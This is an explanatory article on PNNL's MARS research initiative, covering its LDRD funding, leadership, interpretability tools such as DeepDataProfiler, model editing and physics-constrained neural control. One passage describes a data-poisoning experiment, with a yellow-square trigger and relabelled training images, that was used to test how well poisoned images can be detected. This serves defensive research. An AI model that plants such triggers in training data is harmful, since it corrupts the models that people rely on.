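# Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science: the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory research initiative

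## What the initiative was, who paid for it and who ran it

Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science (MARS) was a research initiative at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Richland, Washington. PNNL is a United States government laboratory that the nonprofit Battelle runs for the Department of Energy. MARS supported work on explaining how machine-learning models reach their outputs, building scientific knowledge into those models, making them dependable for the people who work with them, and using them in pure mathematics. PNNL paid for it from its own discretionary research fund. *How Math Reveals the Bleeding Edge of AI* (2025), a feature on PNNL's website, describes MARS as a four-year investment, and the initiative's dated seminars ran from April 2020 to April 2024.

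### Aims and basic terms

Much of the work concerned neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bridge", by passing numbers through a series of steps called layers. In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a table of adjustable numbers W (the weights), adds another adjustable list b, and applies a fixed function f, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting list, f(Wx + b), contains the layer's activations for that input and becomes the input to the next layer.

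Training sets the network's weights. A program runs the network on many examples, computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers often picture a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of all the weights and the height at that point is the loss. Henry Kvinge, a PNNL mathematician whom PNNL interviewed for the 2025 feature, wants training to end in a broad valley, which corresponds to a robust model.

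People call trained neural networks black boxes because a researcher can read every weight in one and still not know why it labeled a photograph as it did. Kvinge warned that models sometimes rely on accidental patterns in how people collected or prepared the data, so a model can do well on a test without learning what it was meant to learn.

*Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science*, the initiative's home page at PNNL, gives the goal as "interpretable domain-aware AI models" that speed up scientific discovery. The models were to reason through problems marked by "partial information and partial model understanding". PNNL called this artificial reasoning, meaning that a machine draws conclusions when the data are incomplete and the scientist's model of the system is only partly right or partly understood. Analysts who look for signs of a secret nuclear weapons program face this problem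 because their data are sparse and past cases are few and unlike one another. The term could fit almost any problem of inference in science, and PNNL used it about that broadly.

Explainability, a term that recurs in the MARS material, is the degree to which a person can find out why a model gave a particular output. Brenda Praggastis, a PNNL data scientist, summarized it as two questions, "Why does this work?" and "How did it know?", in a February 2022 talk on PNNL's MARS seminar list. Praggastis also suggested that more accurate networks are harder for people to understand.

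Reliability means that a model behaves as required in the conditions where people use it, including conditions not covered by its training data. High average accuracy on familiar examples does not guarantee this. Anqi Liu of the California Institute of Technology told the MARS seminar in October 2020 that the cases that matter in robotics or medicine are often poorly represented in the training data, so a model there should become more cautious as its inputs differ more from that data.

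Domain-aware learning is machine learning in which known scientific facts or laws shape the model or its training. Ferdinando Fioretto of Syracuse University told the seminar in April 2023 that data from power systems, materials and fluids obey physical laws, and that a network trained without regard to them can give useless answers. Fioretto said developers can address this by working the constraints into training, or by building a layer that solves a constrained optimization problem, so that the output has the required structure.

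Court Corley, PNNL's chief scientist for AI, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that building physical laws into a model reduces the data and computing time needed to train it, and makes it easier to interpret because it is "bounded by the laws of physics". If that holds, domain-aware learning also serves the other two aims. But it depends on having a law to build in, and viral disease and nuclear proliferation, both subjects of MARS projects, have nothing comparable to the well-known equations for a building's heating system.

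### The money

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory funded MARS through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), which lets a national laboratory choose some of its own research and fund it with a charge on its other work. According to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), the department's forerunner, the Atomic Energy Commission, left its laboratories some money for their own ideas so that they could respond quickly to new science and keep good staff. The department made this a formal program in 1985 and named it LDRD in 1991. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 1991, Congress let laboratories with national security funding spend up to 6 percent of that funding on such research. Later appropriations acts made all of the department's laboratories eligible from fiscal 2006.

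A laboratory collects the charge as overhead, taking a percentage of the cost of all the work it performs except LDRD itself and major construction projects. At PNNL's fiscal 2023 rate of 2.80 percent, a customer with $1 million of work at the laboratory contributed about $28,000. The customers include other agencies, such as the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The Department of Energy has to tell each agency beforehand how much of that agency's money will go to LDRD.

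In its report on the 2004 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee referred to the LDRD "tax" and objected that laboratory directors could pool defense and civilian money at will. Its investigators had found that only a little more than half of the outside customers could reliably certify that LDRD was consistent with their own appropriations. The committee wrote that most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative. A few years earlier it had asked for a separate budget line for LDRD in each program, but the pooled charge remained in place after both complaints.

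Congress has changed the ceiling several times. It was 4 percent in fiscal 2000 and 8 percent in the appropriations acts of 2006 to 2010. Since the act for 2014, it has been 6 percent of the funds that the department makes available for work at the laboratories. This limit applies to PNNL, while the national security laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) have a separate range of 5 to 7 percent.

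PNNL has stayed well below that limit. The laboratory spent $38.25 million on 218 LDRD projects in fiscal 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report to Congress* (2023). For fiscal 2025, the department reports spending of $47.35 million on 229 projects, a rate of 2.99 percent, compared with 4.25 percent for all 17 laboratories together.

Laboratories choose their LDRD projects, but the Department of Energy reviews every proposal and must concur before work starts. A project may normally run for no more than 36 months, although the department allowed some to run longer because of the coronavirus pandemic. A four-year initiative such as MARS therefore had to consist of shorter projects that started and stopped at different times.

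PNNL does not appear to have published a budget for MARS or any evaluation of it, and the cost can't be reliably estimated from the laboratory's spending. That spending averaged about $175,000 per project in fiscal 2023 and $207,000 in fiscal 2025, which began after the last dated MARS seminar. Multiplying the 2023 average by the 27 projects on the MARS list gives about $4.7 million a year, but the 27 did not all run at once. The average also mixes small trial studies with large efforts in fields as far apart as chemistry and grid engineering, and nobody outside the laboratory knows whether MARS projects were typical in size.

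### Leaders, projects and dates

The five leaders PNNL names include Mark Raugas, the initiative lead and chief scientist, who had earlier worked on the laboratory's high-performance data analytics, including efforts to ready the Rust programming language for supercomputing. Brian Kritzstein, the deputy, handled program development, which meant finding sponsors and moving results into use. Mahantesh Halappanavar, a computer scientist who works on graph algorithms and game theory, led AI methods. Emilie Purvine, whose background is in combinatorics and computational topology (the use of computers to study the shape of data), led analytical sciences.

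Brett Jefferson, a mathematical psychologist, led human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and also ran Black Lightning, the project on power grid operators. A psychologist is an unusual choice for one of the five leading posts in a mathematics initiative. The choice fits the aim of reliability because an accurate tool is of little use to an operator who trusts it too much or too little.

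PNNL does not date these appointments or name any earlier leaders, so someone else may have run MARS in its first years.

PNNL sorts the projects into five focus areas:

- Topological and spectral methods for explaining deep learning and improving its performance. Topology describes shape, and spectral methods break a large table of numbers into its dominant patterns. ("Deep" learning uses networks of many layers.)
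- AI-assisted decision support with human factors.
- Domain-aware learning for sequential decisions and control, where each action changes the situation that the next one has to deal with.
- Adversarial modeling and learning to defend cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under computer control.
- The training dynamics of neural networks: how a network changes as training proceeds.

Later sections cover several of the 27 projects: DeepDataProfiler, a tool for tracing a network's decisions; Mega AI, on large models for science and security; and Giant Isopod, on deep learning in pure mathematics. The rest varied widely in subject, including work on an autonomous underwater vehicle and on tuning mass spectrometers.

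Automated Red Teaming is an example of the initiative's security work. In an ordinary red-team exercise, experts attack their own organization's systems, which takes skill and a lot of time. Arnab Bhattacharya and colleagues at PNNL replaced the experts with a program that attacks a simulated system, observes how the system's performance changes, and learns by trial and error which sequence of steps does the most damage. They then set this attacker against a defender in a mathematical game whose solution indicates how to harden the network. Their examples were ransomware and false sensor readings in building systems.

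PNNL's *Artificial Judgment Assistance from teXt* lists Ben Wilson as the leader of the nonproliferation project, which dealt with documents. Analysts have to trace every claim to a source, which they do by hand. The team trained existing language models further on texts from the field and added a way to audit where an answer came from. Megha Subramanian and Alejandro Zuniga reported in January 2022 that the extra training made the models better at short factual questions.

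A structural biology project used images from cryo-electron microscopes, which photograph frozen molecules. Standard software can tell very different proteins apart but tends to miss small variations in shape, which often affect what a protein does. Doo Nam Kim and James Evans trained a network on labeled examples and found that it could separate very similar structures. In January 2022 they were still working on a version that needed no labels. This is harder but more useful, because a biologist looking for an unknown variant has no labeled examples of it.

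Carlos Ortiz Marrero's project was on quantum neural networks, which would run on quantum computers. As such a network grows, the slope of its loss landscape can shrink exponentially until it is too small to guide training. This problem is called a barren plateau. Ortiz Marrero's team found that too much entanglement (the quantum linkage between parts of a system) between the network's visible and hidden units can cause it, and developed a training method to avoid it.

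The best estimate is that MARS ran from early 2020 to some point in 2024, which agrees with PNNL's description of a four-year investment. The exact start is uncertain. The earliest date on PNNL's list of MARS publications and talks is 17 December 2019, for a student's presentation on proteins. The year is probably a mistake for 2020, because the talk's document number falls between those of two talks from December 2020. The next earliest date is 24 February 2020, for a talk in Los Angeles. The first seminar on PNNL's list took place on 28 April 2020, and the last with a full date took place on 18 April 2024. Two other seminars are dated 7 March and 5 September, with no year. They are at the top of the list, which runs roughly from newest to oldest, so some activity may have continued later in 2024 or into 2025.

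### Before and after MARS

MARS gave money and a mathematical emphasis to themes that PNNL was already working on. In *Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Corley, Hodas and colleagues (2018) had identified deep learning on graphs and learning scientific laws from models as promising directions. By the end of 2020, with MARS under way, PNNL's *Artificial Intelligence* presented domain knowledge and explainability as laboratory-wide concerns. It also listed a center for physics-informed machine learning and Sharkzor, a tool that learns to sort images from five to ten examples.

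The effort closest in time to MARS was the Center for Artificial Intelligence-Focused Architectures and Algorithms, which the Department of Energy set up with $5.5 million in 2019, as Cosmic Log's *PNNL plays role in new AI research center* (2019) reported. PNNL's Roberto Gioiosa headed it, with Sandia National Laboratories and Georgia Tech as partners. Gioiosa later spoke at the MARS seminar, so the two efforts shared people, but the department funded the center, and the center's budget was public from the start.

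In June 2023 Robert Rallo, who directed PNNL's computing and mathematics division, used the same seminar to present a laboratory objective called Machine Reasoning for Scientific Discovery. Rallo said existing methods need a lot of data, predict reliably only close to that data, and find patterns without offering new insight into the system. He proposed designing reasoning algorithms and computer hardware together, and connecting them to instruments and simulations so that they could generate the data they needed. This overlaps heavily with the aims of MARS and adds hardware and experiments. But Rallo's abstract does not mention MARS, and the formal relation between the two is unclear.

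The Center for AI @PNNL, which PNNL (2024) describes as a virtual research hub, followed in December 2023. Corley became its director. The center coordinates projects, tools and training across the laboratory. Corley estimated that a fifth of the laboratory's scientists and engineers were using AI.

As MARS wound down, PNNL moved its own money to generative AI, models that produce text, images or code. The 2025 PNNL feature calls the new investment Generative AI: Foundations for the Future and says that Kvinge's team would take up questions there that MARS had opened. The investment's page, PNNL's *Generative AI*, lists research that combines mathematics with generative models as one of the goals. Nathan Hodas, a co-author of the 2018 article, leads the investment. PNNL's *Bridging the Gap* (July 2026) credits Kvinge's later work to a Generative AI for Science, Energy, and Security investment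 and to other LDRD projects. The two investment names may well refer to one program.

The largest of the later efforts is the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it with all 17 national laboratories, and it aims to join supercomputers and AI systems in a national platform for scientific discovery. PNNL's *Foundational AI Investments* lists six Genesis Mission awards that involve the laboratory. Two of the PNNL contacts for these awards had worked on MARS. Soumya Vasisht, who had studied neural networks for control, now has a project on automated experiments. James Evans, from the microscopy project, is helping to build a shared store of biological images for training AI.

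## Explaining what a neural network has learned

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". A researcher could explain the label by describing the network's internal features, the patterns its layers respond to, such as a curved edge or a patch of fur. The researcher could also identify the training photographs that most influenced the label. Someone who has to act on the label may care more about having an explanation they can use, such as a picture that helps them predict when the network will be wrong.

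People call all three "explanation", but success at one does not guarantee success at another. A power grid operator can have no use for an accurate account of a feature, or can be convinced by a picture that misrepresents the network. MARS funded work on all three. The mathematical results on features and training examples are public and fairly detailed, but there is much less evidence about whether they help anyone.

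### DeepDataProfiler

Brenda Praggastis, Emilie Purvine and colleagues built DeepDataProfiler, a free software library for studying networks that classify images. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) sets out the library's main mathematical idea, which is to use a layer's weights to find the patterns the layer amplifies.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) does this by splitting Wx, the product of a layer's weights W and its input x, into a sum of separate parts. Each part measures how far x points along an input direction v, multiplies that measurement by a fixed number s, and outputs the result along a direction u. The directions v and u are called singular vectors, and the numbers s are called singular values. In symbols, Wx is the sum of s⟨x, v⟩u over all the parts, where ⟨x, v⟩ is found by multiplying the matching entries of x and v and adding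 the products.

If the table W has rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) and the input is x = (3, 1), ordinary multiplication gives (2·3 + 2·1, −1·3 + 1·1) = (8, −2). The singular values of W are √8, about 2.83, and √2, about 1.41.

- For 2.83, the input direction is (0.71, 0.71) and the output direction is (1, 0). The input measures 2.83 along its direction, and 2.83 × 2.83 = 8, so this part of the output is (8, 0).
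- For 1.41, the input direction is (−0.71, 0.71) and the output direction is (0, 1). The input measures −1.41, and 1.41 × −1.41 = −2, so this part is (0, −2).

The parts add up to (8, −2). Praggastis and colleagues call the numbers 8 and −2 the signals. Each signal here affects a single neuron (the unit that produces one number in a layer's output) only because the rows of this W are perpendicular. In a real layer, each part usually spreads over many neurons.

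Image networks rely on convolutional layers, which apply small filters to an image one patch at a time. The team flattened each filter into a row and each patch into a column to get a table that the SVD can split. This gives the second convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, 64 singular values, compared with about 3.2 million under a rival method that writes out every filter at every position. The team compared the two methods using an existing measure that predicts a network's accuracy on new images from its singular values. Across three families of networks, the team's compact table gave considerably better predictions.

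The program next selects influential features. For each image, it averages the signal along each direction over all the patches. A direction is significant for that image if the average passes a threshold near the top of the layer's usual range. It is significant for a class, such as the digit 7, if it is significant for enough of the class's images (75 percent in most of the examples). The program then groups directions that are significant for the same classes and arranges them in a hierarchy, with directions shared by many classes at the top and those specific to a few lower down.

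The team found ten significant directions in the second layer of a small network for reading handwritten digits. The directions fell into four groups, one of which was significant for all ten digits. Part of the hierarchy below that group seemed to separate images by how much of each was background.

The DeepDataProfiler library also follows links between layers. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe how it breaks a network into a weighted graph, called a profile, of neurons and "synapses", their word for the connections from one layer to the next.

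A user looks at two kinds of image to find out what a direction responds to. The first is a feature visualization, which the program makes by repeatedly changing an image's pixels to increase the signal. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes feature visualization from attribution, the study of what in an input led to a particular output. The second kind is a real image from the dataset that already produces a strong signal. The team used both because artificial images can mislead. Adding up the signal over every position can spread a feature across the picture when real images have it in one place.

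Praggastis and colleagues noticed that, for VGG-16 trained on small photographs, the visualizations for living things had softer edges than those for vehicles. This visual impression does not establish that the network relies on soft edges.

They chose not to begin with a list of human concepts, because a network might use a legitimate feature that nobody has thought to name. This is a sensible choice for science, where the unnamed feature may be the discovery. MARS work on pure mathematics used interpretability this way, to look for rules. But someone still has to work out what each direction means, and the team regarded turning directions into recognizable pictures as its greatest remaining challenge. PNNL lists a March 2022 talk in which Davis Brown and Praggastis applied the tool to nuclear forensics data, for a workshop on international safeguards.

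### Which changes to the weights make no difference

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. In the MARS-funded paper *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey and Brown, with Tegan Emerson and Henry Kvinge, worked out which of these differences in weights come from the fixed function applied after each multiplication by the weights. They focused mainly on ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

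A developer can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's output by reordering the next layer's weights to match. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can also leave the network's output unchanged. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect. The factor must be positive because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently.

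Godfrey and colleagues proved that a reversible linear change before ReLU can be matched by one after it exactly when the first change reorders the neurons, scales them by positive numbers, or does both. They call these changes the intertwiner group. A rotation that mixes two neurons is not in the group. For example, ReLU turns both (3, −1) and (3, −2) into (3, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about (2.83, 1.41) and (3.54, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No linear change after ReLU can match this rotation, because it would have to turn (3, 0) into two different results.

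A neuron's position in its layer and the raw size of its activation are therefore meaningless when comparing two networks. But the neurons as a set have a special status in a ReLU network, because every allowed change turns one neuron into a rescaled copy of another, never into a mixture. Without the ReLU, any reversible mixture of neurons would work equally well, and there would be no mathematical reason to look at individual neurons.

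The team tested this with an existing method that counts how many neurons match concepts from a fixed list. In a standard image network with ReLU, the count fell when they rotated the activations away from single neurons. The count didn't fall in a version without ReLU at that point, and it rose in a third network, also without ReLU. However, the networks without ReLU had far fewer matching neurons before the rotation.

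Neurons can have special status without each having one clear meaning. In another experiment, the team joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling of neurons at the join. In all but one of the layers tested, the hybrid came within 10 percentage points of the original accuracy of about 91 percent. When the team allowed any linear transformation at the join, the hybrid nearly matched the original accuracy. This suggests that much of the difference between separately trained networks is reordering and rescaling, but some information is arranged across neurons in ways that those changes can't undo.

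Rescaling also causes a problem for DeepDataProfiler. In the earlier example, the table with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) turns the input (1, 3) into the signals 8 and 2. Multiplying the second row by 10 and dividing the matching outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's final output unchanged, but the signals become 8 and 20, and the second direction now has the largest singular value. A ranking by singular value or signal therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Godfrey and colleagues point out that weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, limits the freedom to rescale, so the problem may be smaller in practice. Even so, a strong signal alone is weak evidence that a feature matters to the output.

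Later researchers have looked for better units of analysis than neurons or singular vectors. Single neurons often respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns, a problem called superposition. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) discusses dictionary learning as an alternative. This method finds a new set of directions in a layer's activations, with the aim that each one corresponds to a single pattern. DeepDataProfiler also used directions instead of neurons, but it found them with the SVD, which requires them to be perpendicular and gives no more of them than the layer has neurons. Dictionary learning has neither restriction, so it is better suited to a layer that represents more features than it has neurons.

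*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), which cites the work of Godfrey and colleagues, describes another problem in comparing networks, caused by symmetries in the test inputs rather than in the network.

### Tracing an output to training examples

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced a network with a simpler model that shows how much each training example contributes to an output. MARS partly funded the work. Tony Chiang of PNNL, one of the researchers, had given talks on related theory as part of the initiative.

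The simpler model, or surrogate, depends on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Engel and colleagues used a version of the neural tangent kernel, which compares inputs by how the network's outputs would change if each weight changed slightly. Two inputs are similar if the same weight changes would affect the outputs for both in the same way, even if the inputs look different to a person. The team's version, the trace neural tangent kernel, combines these comparisons across all the output classes and scales them so that identical inputs have a similarity of 1.

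To score a new image for the class "dog", the surrogate multiplies the image's similarity to each training image by a learned weight, sums the results, and adds a constant. Each training image's contribution is its term in the sum plus an equal share of the constant. The contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's score, so they explain the surrogate completely. How well they explain the network depends on how closely the surrogate agrees with it.

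Earlier researchers had often checked this by comparing accuracy, which is a poor test because two models can each be right 90 percent of the time and fail on different images. Engel and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct class, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It is based on whether the two models rank each pair of test inputs in the same order. A value of 1 means they always do, 0 means the rankings have no relation, and −1 means the orders are always opposite.

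Across eight combinations of network and dataset, tau ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, which the team calls high faithfulness. The surrogate's accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the network's. But if there are no ties, a tau of 0.70 means the two models rank about 15 percent of pairs in opposite order. The surrogate is good enough for studying a network's general behavior, but risky to rely on for explaining a single decision.

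The full calculation is also slow, taking 389 hours for ResNet18, an image network, and 1,200 hours for BERT, a language model. Compressing the data with random projections cut the time to 1.12 hours for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT. Tau fell only from 0.776 to 0.737 for ResNet18 and from 0.809 to 0.800 for BERT.

The conjugate kernel, which takes less computation, compares only the activations near the end of the network. Saad Qadeer of PNNL told the MARS seminar in May 2023 that, for predicting smooth functions, it is provably only slightly worse than the neural tangent kernel and sometimes much better. In the classification tests of Engel and colleagues it did clearly worse, with a tau of 0.630 for ResNet18 and 0.52 for BERT. The results are compatible because the tasks differ, but a user can't assume that the conjugate kernel will be good enough.

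In the most practical test, the researchers sabotaged a network by putting a yellow square on a tenth of its training images and changing their labels. The network learned to give any image with a square the label they had chosen. They then flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had been altered. With the trace kernel, this caught every sabotaged test image with almost no false alarms. With the conjugate kernel, it missed about half, and nearly all its alarms were false. Because the researchers already knew which training images were bad, the test shows that the method can trace a failure to a known source, but finding an unknown source would be harder.

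Engel and colleagues also found a problem with the common practice of explaining an output by showing the user a few training examples. In these experiments, the contributions always came from the bulk of the training data, and even the top images added little by comparison. Showing someone the top five may therefore give a false idea of how the network reached its answer.

### Finding and repairing failures

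In MARS seminars in January and April 2024, Davis Brown took up the idea that a researcher who understands why a network fails should be able to fix it. According to the abstract PNNL published, Brown's team used interpretability tools to find failures with 100 to 1,000 times less effort preparing data, and then repaired the models using few resources. The abstract does not include the basis for that figure.

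*Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) studies model editing, which changes a few of a trained network's weights to correct a specific fault. In one example, a classifier recognized vehicles on roads but did worse with vehicles on snow. To fix this, a program replaces the road in each training photograph with snow, then adjusts a layer until its activations for the snowy picture nearly match those for the original. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for both pictures, so the network should give them the same label.

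To look for side effects, the team tested the edited models on blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, and on paintings and drawings of familiar objects. Editing nearly always made the models less robust, both on their original task and on the newly corrected one. The loss tended to be smaller when the edit changed only a small part of the network.

Brown and colleagues then proposed a gentler method, 1-layer interpolation. The developer retrains a single layer, then takes a weighted average of the old and new weights, (1 − α)W + αW′, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.25, a weight that retraining changed from 2 to 4 becomes 2.5. The developer can choose α to balance the correction against the damage.

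The researchers tested this on CLIP, a large model that links images and text, in three tasks, which were reading digits, reading house numbers and estimating distances in driving scenes. On the distance task, retraining a well-chosen layer preserved more accuracy on corrupted images than retraining the whole network, at every value of α they measured. On the other two tasks, the advantage appeared only when α was close to 1, and retraining the whole network gave a better balance between the old task and the new. Retraining some layers gave worse results than retraining the whole network. The researchers did not test language models.

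These experiments are only indirect evidence that interpretability helps with repair. The faults were already known, so the experiments did not test the discovery step that Brown described in 2024. Edits to different layers also sometimes corrected a fault about equally well, so a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the fault was located there.

### Whether people can use the pictures

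Black Lightning, the MARS project on power grid operators, included a study of whether people can interpret feature visualizations. Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist at PNNL, described it to the MARS seminar in December 2023, along with three studies of operators' trust and the readiness of AI tools. It is the MARS study most relevant to the claim that pictures of features explain anything to users. But PNNL's published abstract includes neither results nor the number of participants, and the team does not appear to have published the study elsewhere, so the claim remains unsupported in the public record of MARS.

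Research outside PNNL gives some reason to doubt how much feature visualizations help people understand a network. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people images that strongly activate one unit of a network, then asked which of two altered pictures would activate that unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. People were right 68 percent of the time with feature visualizations, 66 to 67 percent with other kinds of image, such as real photographs, and 60 percent with no reference images.

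The visualizations helped a little, but hardly more than ordinary photographs, which are much easier to produce. In an earlier experiment by much the same group, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), the photographs helped more. These results support showing real images in DeepDataProfiler, and suggest that they may be more useful than its visualizations. Neither experiment used singular vectors, though, which people might find easier or harder to interpret.

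A picture can also be easy to understand but wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presents accurate networks that researchers built to produce almost any feature visualizations they liked. The pictures from such a network need not have any meaningful connection to how it processes an image. To detect this, a user study has to ask people to predict what the network will do, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, rather than ask whether a picture makes sense to them.

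*VITAL* (2025) tries to improve the visualizations by steering each one toward the activation patterns that real images produce and reducing the influence of features irrelevant to the neuron being visualized. It reports more understandable images, based partly on a study with human participants. DeepDataProfiler could in principle use the same approach to make its optimized images recognizable, which was the problem Praggastis and colleagues most wanted to solve.

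*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measures interpretability by testing whether a person can predict where a feature will be active in a new image, and whether a person can name the feature. Either test would suit DeepDataProfiler's directions and would provide the evidence missing from the published MARS work.

How easily people can interpret a network's features may also depend on the network. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) ran a prediction test on features they extracted with sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning. People found the features of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) consistently harder to interpret than those of models trained on labeled images. DeepDataProfiler's main published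 demonstrations used VGG-16 and a small digit reader, both trained on labeled images, so its pictures would probably be harder to read on the foundation models that many developers now start from.

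## Building in scientific knowledge and earning operators' trust

The explanation tools that MARS funded mostly examine a network after training, while domain-aware learning tries to influence what the network learns.

A developer can build scientific knowledge into a network that predicts office temperature by fixing part of its form, for example by giving the heating and the weather separate sub-networks whose effects add up. The fixed form applies to every input the network receives. The developer can also add a penalty to the loss whenever a prediction breaks a physical limit, but this only discourages violations during training. A third option is to leave the network and the loss unchanged and choose specialist training data, such as records from similar buildings, but this guarantees nothing about any single output.

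Ján Drgoňa, Aaron Tuor, Draguna Vrabie and colleagues at PNNL worked on fixed forms and penalties, mainly for controlling physical equipment.

### A neural model of a changing system

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what it will do next. For a building, the state includes the temperatures of the walls as well as the rooms. Skomski, Vasisht and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Block Nonlinear Neural Dynamical Models*, predicted the next state with the equation

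x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + g(u(t)).

Here x(t) is the state at step t, and u(t) contains the control inputs and any measured outside influences. The functions f and g can each be a neural network or a plain table of weights. Another part of the model turns the state into predicted sensor readings. Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so another network estimates the starting state from recent readings.

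This separation lets a developer add a fact about one part of the system. For example, buildings lose heat, so temperature differences inside them should fade when the heating is off. In the model, f should therefore shrink differences, which also keeps a small error in the starting temperature from ruining later predictions. If two predictions start 1 degree apart and each step shrinks the gap to at most 0.9 of its size, the gap is at most about 0.35 degrees after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. If each step instead stretched the gap by a factor of 1.1, it would be about 2.6 degrees after ten steps and 117 after fifty.

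Damping does not remove a mistake that recurs. If the first model also misses 0.3 degrees of heat at every step, its error approaches 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … = 3 degrees and can stay there indefinitely, even though the model is stable.

One way to enforce the shrinking is to build f's table of weights from positive numbers and keep the sum of each row between two chosen limits. For example, a row of (0.5, 0.4) turns differences of 1 and 1 into 0.9, and differences of 1 and −1 into 0.1. Its output is never more than 0.9 times the largest difference it receives. The limits hold throughout training because the program freely adjusts other numbers and calculates the table from them.

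Limiting each table does not guarantee the same limit for the whole network, because the team usually applied GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, between tables. GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so a table limited to 0.9 followed by GELU can stretch a small difference by a factor of about 1.02. Skomski and colleagues suggested that a network built from stable parts should itself be stable, but left the formal proof to future work.

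Penalties are simpler. If a room should never exceed 24 degrees, a prediction of 26 has a violation of max(0, 26 − 24) = 2, and a prediction of 23 has a violation of 0. The program multiplies violations by a chosen weight and adds them to the loss. The team also penalized abrupt changes of state and inputs with implausibly strong effects, since a 1-degree change outdoors can't cause a 2-degree change inside a building within 15 minutes.

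Skomski and colleagues tested these ideas on a chemical reactor, a pair of connected water tanks and a flying body. They trained the models on the first third of each record, then had them predict the rest without corrections. The best models with built-in knowledge had a mean squared error about two-thirds lower than plain networks for the reactor and the flying body, and about 90 percent lower for the tanks.

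The hard limits on the tables contributed little, since the best reactor and tank models did not use them. Separating the parts of the model mattered most for the tanks, but the best model of the flying body had no such separation. Some built-in assumptions were also wrong. The penalty on abrupt changes made predictions worse for the tanks and the reactor, which do change abruptly.

The gain was smaller on real data from an office building in Richland. Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2020), in *Physics-constrained Deep Learning of Multi-zone Building Thermal Dynamics*, trained models of 20 zones on ten days of readings, used the next ten days to choose among the models, and tested on ten more. A plain network had a mean squared error of 0.560. Adding penalties reduced the error to 0.545, and adding both penalties and separate parts reduced it to 0.488, 13 percent below the plain network. The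 best model again had no hard limits on its tables. Such limits helped only some of the models trained on shorter predictions.

### Training a controller through the model

A good model is useful for deciding what to do. In model predictive control (MPC), a standard engineering method, a controller measures the system, searches for the sequence of actions that the model predicts will perform best, carries out the first action, and repeats. The search can be too slow for a cheap processor or a fast machine. Explicit MPC avoids this search by computing the answers beforehand and storing them as a set of regions, each with its own formula. But the number of regions grows exponentially as the controller looks further ahead.

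Drgoňa, Kiš and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Predictive Control*, replaced the stored answers with a neural network. MARS funded the work. The team first trained a model of the system and froze its weights, then trained the controller by repeating these steps:

1. Generate a starting situation, a target and a set of limits.
2. Have the controller propose actions for the next 32 steps.
3. Use the model to predict their results.
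4. Compute a loss from the distance to the target, the size of sudden changes in the actions, and any violations of the limits.
5. Calculate, through the model, how each of the controller's weights affected the loss, and adjust the weights to lower it.

Suppose a room is x degrees above its target. The model predicts that the next value of x will be 0.9x + u, and the controller sets the action u = −kx, where k is its only weight. If x is 1 and k is 0.2, the prediction is 0.7 and the squared error is 0.49. Raising k lowers the prediction by the same amount, so the slope of the squared error is 2 × 0.7 × (−1) = −1.4. To reduce the error, the program raises k by a tenth of 1.4, to 0.34, and the prediction falls to 0.56. The advantage over training a network to imitate an existing controller is that nobody has to supply the right action in advance.

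The researchers tried the method on a laboratory device in which a fan blows air up a tube to hold a float at a chosen height. The neural controller's mean squared error was 1.76, about a fifth of the 8.97 for explicit MPC, and neither controller broke the height limits. The comparison was uneven, because the neural controller had a more flexible model, predicted 8 seconds ahead and was given target changes in advance, while explicit MPC had a linear model and predicted 1.25 seconds ahead. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the training method.

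The savings in storage are more convincing because both controllers predicted the same number of steps ahead. With ten steps, explicit MPC needed 66.5 hours of preparation and 65,200 kilobytes of storage, while the neural controller needed about six minutes and 17 kilobytes.

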